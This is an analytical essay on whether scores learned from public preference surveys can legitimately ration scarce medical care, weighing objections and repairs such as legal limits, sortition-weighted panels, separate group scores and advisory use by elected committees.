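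Online platforms, by contrast, increasingly infer what people want from data about their behaviour. A platform that has estimated what the first firm will pay can set a minimum price of $9 and keep most of the difference. Viljoen and colleagues cite evidence that Google has learned to set minimum prices for search advertising in this way. They argue that such systems still benefit from the prestige of rules that respected people's choices, although the designers no longer need those choices.

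People who answer a rationing survey are in a better position than the firms because they answer on purpose. But a fitted score still extends their answers to patients they never considered.

Defenders of learned objectives can answer that a legislature may authorise the survey in advance, as it authorises an independent agency. Battisti and Mannelli instead want an elected politician, or someone elected politicians appoint, to choose the criteria after hearing from experts who have no vote. In their view, science offers a shared method for settling disputes about facts, but there is no comparable method for disputes about values, so a democracy resorts to majority rule. Rationing is too detailed for a referendum, so the decision falls to elected representatives. They add that governments already divide money between health care and education, which also depends on values, and see no reason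 to treat the choice between patients differently.

Pairwise questions weaken the point about referendums because they break a detailed rule into choices that ordinary people can make. But they don't give voters anyone to remove from office, so the objection still defeats the claim that an accurate prediction has authority of its own. It doesn't rule out using a score if the right legislature understands the score and adopts it, though the authority then comes from the statute.

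Making the answers binding also gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. Suppose half of them want life expectancy to have 40% of the weight and half want 60%. Honest answers average 50%. If the first half report 20% while the others stay honest, the average falls to the 40% the first half want. A discussion from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that groups can do this without colluding, because each member gains by it. Using the median instead of the average prevents the problem when there is one weight to set, but a median is harder to define for several weights at once. Voters in elections can be tactical too, but designers of a learned objective want honest answers so they can measure opinion, and making those answers binding to give the objective authority undermines that honesty.

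### Rights

Most respondents may sincerely want a rule that the law forbids, but a survey result cannot waive protection from discrimination. In 1992, the federal government rejected Oregon's Medicaid rationing plan, which drew on a public survey, because it found that the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act.

The usual defence of majority rule is also weaker here. Coyne notes that people accept majority rule more easily when they vote on many issues, because those who lose on one can win on another. Under rationing scores, the same people may lose repeatedly. Das, following Elster, warns that decisions that each look fair within one institution can together seriously disadvantage one group. Someone with a short life expectancy might rank slightly lower for a ventilator, a lung and a heart, and no single agency would be responsible for the combined effect.

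One reply is that constitutions also limit elected majorities, and nobody concludes for that reason that elections are illegitimate. A score can operate within the same limits. Battisti and Mannelli give a similar answer to the fear that politicians would choose discriminatory criteria. In their proposal, expert advisers would check the choice against existing law, and other democratic institutions could challenge it if the advisers failed.

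This reply largely succeeds where the law is clear, but it helps less where the law is unsettled, as American law is on ranking patients by expected years of life. Legal limits are also only a minimum, since a rationing score could comply with every statute and still not help the worst-off patients. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues, using the assignment of students to schools, that satisfying individual preferences about a limited resource may hinder distributive justice.

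### Reasons

In the first ventilator example, doubling the weight for age would give the ventilator to the 40-year-old instead of the 70-year-old. The hospital could tell the older patient's family that age lowered their relative's score by 2.80 points and the other patient's by only 1.60, but the family would still not know why being older should lower a patient's score at all.

Battisti and Mannelli explain why patients who are denied treatment are owed a justification beyond the calculation itself. In a public health system, they have the same initial claim to treatment as the patients who receive it. Anyone who treats the two groups differently needs general and impartial reasons that both could accept. A weight fitted to people's preferences may mix such reasons with judgments of social worth that no hospital could defend in public.

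One possible justification for letting a learned objective decide is simply that it satisfies the public's preferences. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) rejects that kind of justification for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Researchers in that field assume that satisfying users' preferences is good for the users, but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are connected. The justification is even weaker for rationing. A person who likes a recommended film at least gets to watch it, but a respondent who prefers to save the younger patient gets no benefit that could be weighed against the older patient's death.

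A better reply compares the score with a statute. Legislators often vote for the same law for different reasons, and some of their reasons are bad. Citizens accept the law anyway because they accept how it was made. If that is enough for a statute, a patient who loses out could also be obliged to accept the result of a fair survey without agreeing with any respondent's reasons.

The comparison with legislation only partly works. Legislators defend a bill in public and opponents can attack their reasons, whereas people who answer a questionnaire never have to explain their choices. An agency could fit the weights and then publish a justification for each one. But if its staff found no acceptable justification for a weight, they would have to change it, and that weight would no longer come from the survey. The objection therefore succeeds against any score whose authority is supposed to come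 from the survey alone.

### Representation

Surveys can leave out the people with the most at stake, and designers choose the features before anyone answers. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, teaches that every technical choice in preference learning is also a choice about fairness. For example, a program that decides which question to ask next also affects who gets asked, and therefore whose views the learned objective reflects.

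How people's answers are combined also matters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* tests methods against axioms, the basic conditions that theorists expect a sound voting rule to meet. It finds that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of related models fail some of them, and proposes replacements that do better. In a 2026 paper, Procaccia criticizes standard chatbot training for largely sidestepping how to reconcile people's conflicting preferences. He proposes working directly with a system's effects on people's welfare, which makes the choice of how to combine their interests explicit. These proposals improve the available methods, but someone still has to decide which one to use.

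A sample that perfectly matches the population may still be the wrong one. Coyne distinguishes representation, in which each group has its share of the population, from diversity, in which the sample includes a wide range of experience. Proportions matter if the answers are supposed to carry authority, but if the answers are evidence of how a rule could hurt people, those who would be hurt may notice things that everyone else misses. A representative sample of 1,000 adults might contain one or two people who use a ventilator at home. An agency that wanted to know how a rule affects such people would need to ask many more of them.

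Defenders will point again to the committees that ration now, and on sampling they have a good case. An agency can recruit respondents at random, pay them and survey extra people from small groups, which is harder to do with a committee of twelve. The choice of features is harder to fix, since even the kidney researchers, who asked the public to suggest features, made the final selection themselves. If another survey were used to settle that selection, someone would have to design that survey too.

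Legislatures also have people who control the agenda, but voters know who they are and can replace them. That accountability makes the same power less objectionable. Concerns about representation are mostly a reason to improve surveys, but they are a sound objection to letting a research team's choices bind patients.

### Contestability

A patient who ranks low may complain that her record is wrong, that her case is unusual in a way the features miss, or that the weights are unfair. A score makes the first complaint easy to settle, because staff can correct the record and recalculate within seconds. The second requires people who are allowed to depart from the score, such as the review boards for lung transplant candidates. The third requires a body that can change the weights for everyone.

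The survey respondents can't serve as the body that hears patients' complaints. They finished their questionnaires months or years earlier, and many were anonymous online workers. Another survey would produce new weights, but it would not resolve a complaint, because the respondents would not hear the patient's argument. Somebody would also have to decide when to run the new survey. If the new weights differed slightly because people's answers are unstable, some patients would fall in the ranking for no reason that anyone could give them.

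Formulas are easier to challenge than human discretion in one respect. A lawyer can show that a score disadvantages one group by running it on a thousand pairs of patients who differ in a single fact, but can't make a committee repeat its meetings with one fact changed. An agency can also create an appeals board for decisions based on a score, set deadlines and publish the outcomes. An appeal over a ventilator might have to finish within an hour, whether the decision came from a score, a doctor or a committee.

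So a learned objective can be open to challenge, and the objection doesn't apply to a well-designed system. But an appeals board can answer the third complaint only if it can change the weights, and that power lets it overrule the respondents. An institution that wants real appeals therefore cannot treat the learned objective as final.

### Accountability for reasonableness

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for such decisions, called accountability for reasonableness. They started from the fact that people who disagree about principles can still accept a fair process. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the test's four conditions. The table applies them to a score with a short list of features, like the ventilator score.

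| Condition | What it requires | What a learned score provides | What people must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the decisions and the reasons for them | Features and weights | Reasons |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people could agree that the reasons are relevant | Nothing | A defence of each feature and weight |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge decisions and get them changed | Quick recalculation | A body that can grant exceptions and change weights |
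| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure the other conditions hold | Records that a regulator can check | A regulator |

Publicity is the condition that a score seems most likely to meet, but the weights must also be justified, not just published. In the first wave of Covid-19, the Italian society of intensive care doctors published criteria for allocating scarce intensive care, which at least let people know the rules in advance. Battisti and Mannelli argue that this was not enough, because a team of doctors usually lacks the ethical and legal expertise to justify such rules. A team of engineers with survey data has the same problem.

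The relevance condition is the hardest to meet, partly because critics have long complained that Daniels and Sabin leave unclear which reasons count as relevant. Battisti and Mannelli suggest that, at a minimum, reasons must be logical, start from stated assumptions, fit the evidence, and be general and impartial. Under that standard, an agency might defend a weight for age with the "fair innings" argument, but not by saying that the model fitted the data well. The survey may help, but only if it asked people for their reasons and shows that the public shares the agency's.

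Existing institutions often fail the test too. The Canadian waiting-time programme only partly met the relevance condition. Its panels tried to rely on justifiable factors such as scientific evidence, but never stated their reasons or applied them consistently. A learned score would have made the programme more consistent, but it would not have supplied the missing reasons.

Enforcement is easy to overlook because it concerns the institution using the score. A hospital that promises to publish its weights and hear appeals could stop doing so once a shortage begins. A regulator could compare each decision with the recorded score, much as HRSA tracks lungs allocated out of list order, but only if a law or contract requires the hospital to keep the records and accept the findings.

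### What the proposed repairs can fix

Researchers and critics have proposed several ways to make learned objectives more acceptable. The table shows which of the objections each one answers.

| Repair | Authority | Rights | Reasons | Representation | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits fixed before learning | No | Mostly | No | No | Partly |
| Respondents weighted like a panel drawn by lot | No | No | No | Partly | No |
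| A separate score for each group | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Advisory use with a published decision | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

**Legal limits.** Before the survey, an agency can decide which results the law forbids and exclude them whatever respondents answer. Das describes a 2018 proposal of this type for homeless young people, which makes the best use of available resources while meeting a policymaker's fairness requirements. Fixing the limits first also stops the agency from choosing limits to suit the results, and it gives patients specific grounds for complaint if the score breaks those limits.

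The questionnaire should sometimes show a patient's disability even if the objective is banned from giving it weight. If respondents see only that a patient has a short life expectancy, some may guess that the patient is disabled and give the patient lower priority for that reason. The weight estimated for life expectancy will then include that prejudice. If respondents see both facts, the designers can estimate a separate weight for each and discard the one for disability. They would still have to test whether the remaining weights disadvantage disabled patients. This method also does not show why the permitted weights should bind anyone.

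**Panels drawn by lot.** *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tested its proposal on chatbots, not on rationing. The Cornell researchers began with 1,394 people who had compared chatbot answers for a public dataset. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A program then designed a lottery over the panels that met the quotas, giving the person least likely to be chosen as high a chance as possible.

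For the "hard panel", they used the lottery to draw 145 people and trained a model only on those people's answers. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone but weighted each person's answers by that person's chance of being drawn. Suppose a pool has eight young people and two old people, and a panel of four must have two of each. Both old people are certain to be drawn, and each young person has a 25% chance. Each old person's answers therefore count four times as much as a young person's, and the two age groups have equal influence. The researchers prove that the soft method trains the model towards the average of all the panels the lottery could draw.

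They compared these models with one trained on all the answers without weighting them, one trained on answers from 230 people marked in the dataset as representative of Americans, and one with no such training. The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write for chatbots in an earlier project. Each model answered 3,000 questions based on the principles, and another AI model, GPT-5.2, ranked the answers to each question five times.

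With the largest model tested, the hard panel beat the unweighted version 61.8% of the time and the version based on 230 people 57.6% of the time. The soft panel beat the unweighted version only 52.0% of the time, a very small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps between the methods were smaller in the smaller models.

These results support sortition less strongly than the hard panel's lead suggests. The soft panel uses the same quotas and all the data, yet it barely did better than no weighting. The hard panel's larger lead may therefore come from something else, such as a lucky draw or repeated training on a smaller set of answers. The researchers trained the hard-panel and 230-person models for fewer steps to check whether they had just changed more during training, and the ranking stayed the same. But none of the five models was trained on 145 people picked at random,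 which would have been the most useful comparison.

The panel was also less American than its quotas imply, because only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The researchers accepted this to recruit enough people, and they acknowledge that matching a population's demographics "is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy".

For rationing, the method would correct a sample that was too young or too white. But the quotas apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and older people and still have very few older women. Disability was not among the seven characteristics, and adding it would still leave disabled people in a minority. The designers would also still choose the features and the wording.

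**Separate scores.** An agency can fit a score for each group and compare the results before combining anything. Suppose disabled people are 10% of respondents and the agency must choose between two rules:

Rule X: 0.8 for non-disabled people, 0.2 for disabled people

Rule Y: 0.7 for non-disabled people, 0.6 for disabled people

The weighted average is 0.74 for X and 0.69 for Y, so a pooled score favours X. A rule that prioritises the less satisfied group picks Y, because the lower group score is 0.6 for Y and 0.2 for X. Coyne discusses a 2024 training method that similarly prioritises the groups whose preferences the model has so far fitted worst. He also describes "jury learning", in which designers model every respondent and then decide how many jurors of each kind should determine the result.

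Separate scores make the conflict visible and give disabled people evidence for a complaint, but the agency must still decide what to do about the conflict. Always following the least satisfied group would give a small group great power over everyone else, and that power would depend on how the agency defined the groups. Comparing the scores requires a common scale, which was also a problem in the heart study. In jury learning, whoever picks the jury has much of the power the method was supposed to share.

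**Advisory use.** The remaining repair is to drop the claim that the learned objective should decide and use it only as advice. Revel and Pénigaud accept using AI to elicit preferences as a way to discover where people agree and make sense of their views. They warn against using it for binding decisions, partly because the setting in which people answer shapes the preferences they express. Under this approach, an agency would publish the survey's results, then announce its own rule and explain where and why the rule departs from those results.

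Battisti and Mannelli's committee could do this job. They suggest it might include five politicians, three from the governing majority and two from the opposition, so that the minority's view is heard. If the constitution lets the politicians set the rule, they would answer for its authority and the reasons for it. Voters could remove them, and courts could review their decisions. The public's answers would still matter, because politicians who ignored a clear result would have to say so openly.

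A committee might approve whatever the computer produced. If the designers present one set of weights to three decimal places, busy members may treat it as a finding and debate only the exceptions. If the designers present several sets, as a fuller version of the heart study should, the committee would have to choose one and publish its reason. Individual patients would still need a separate appeal, since even a committee that sets the weights well can't foresee every case to which a hospital will apply them.
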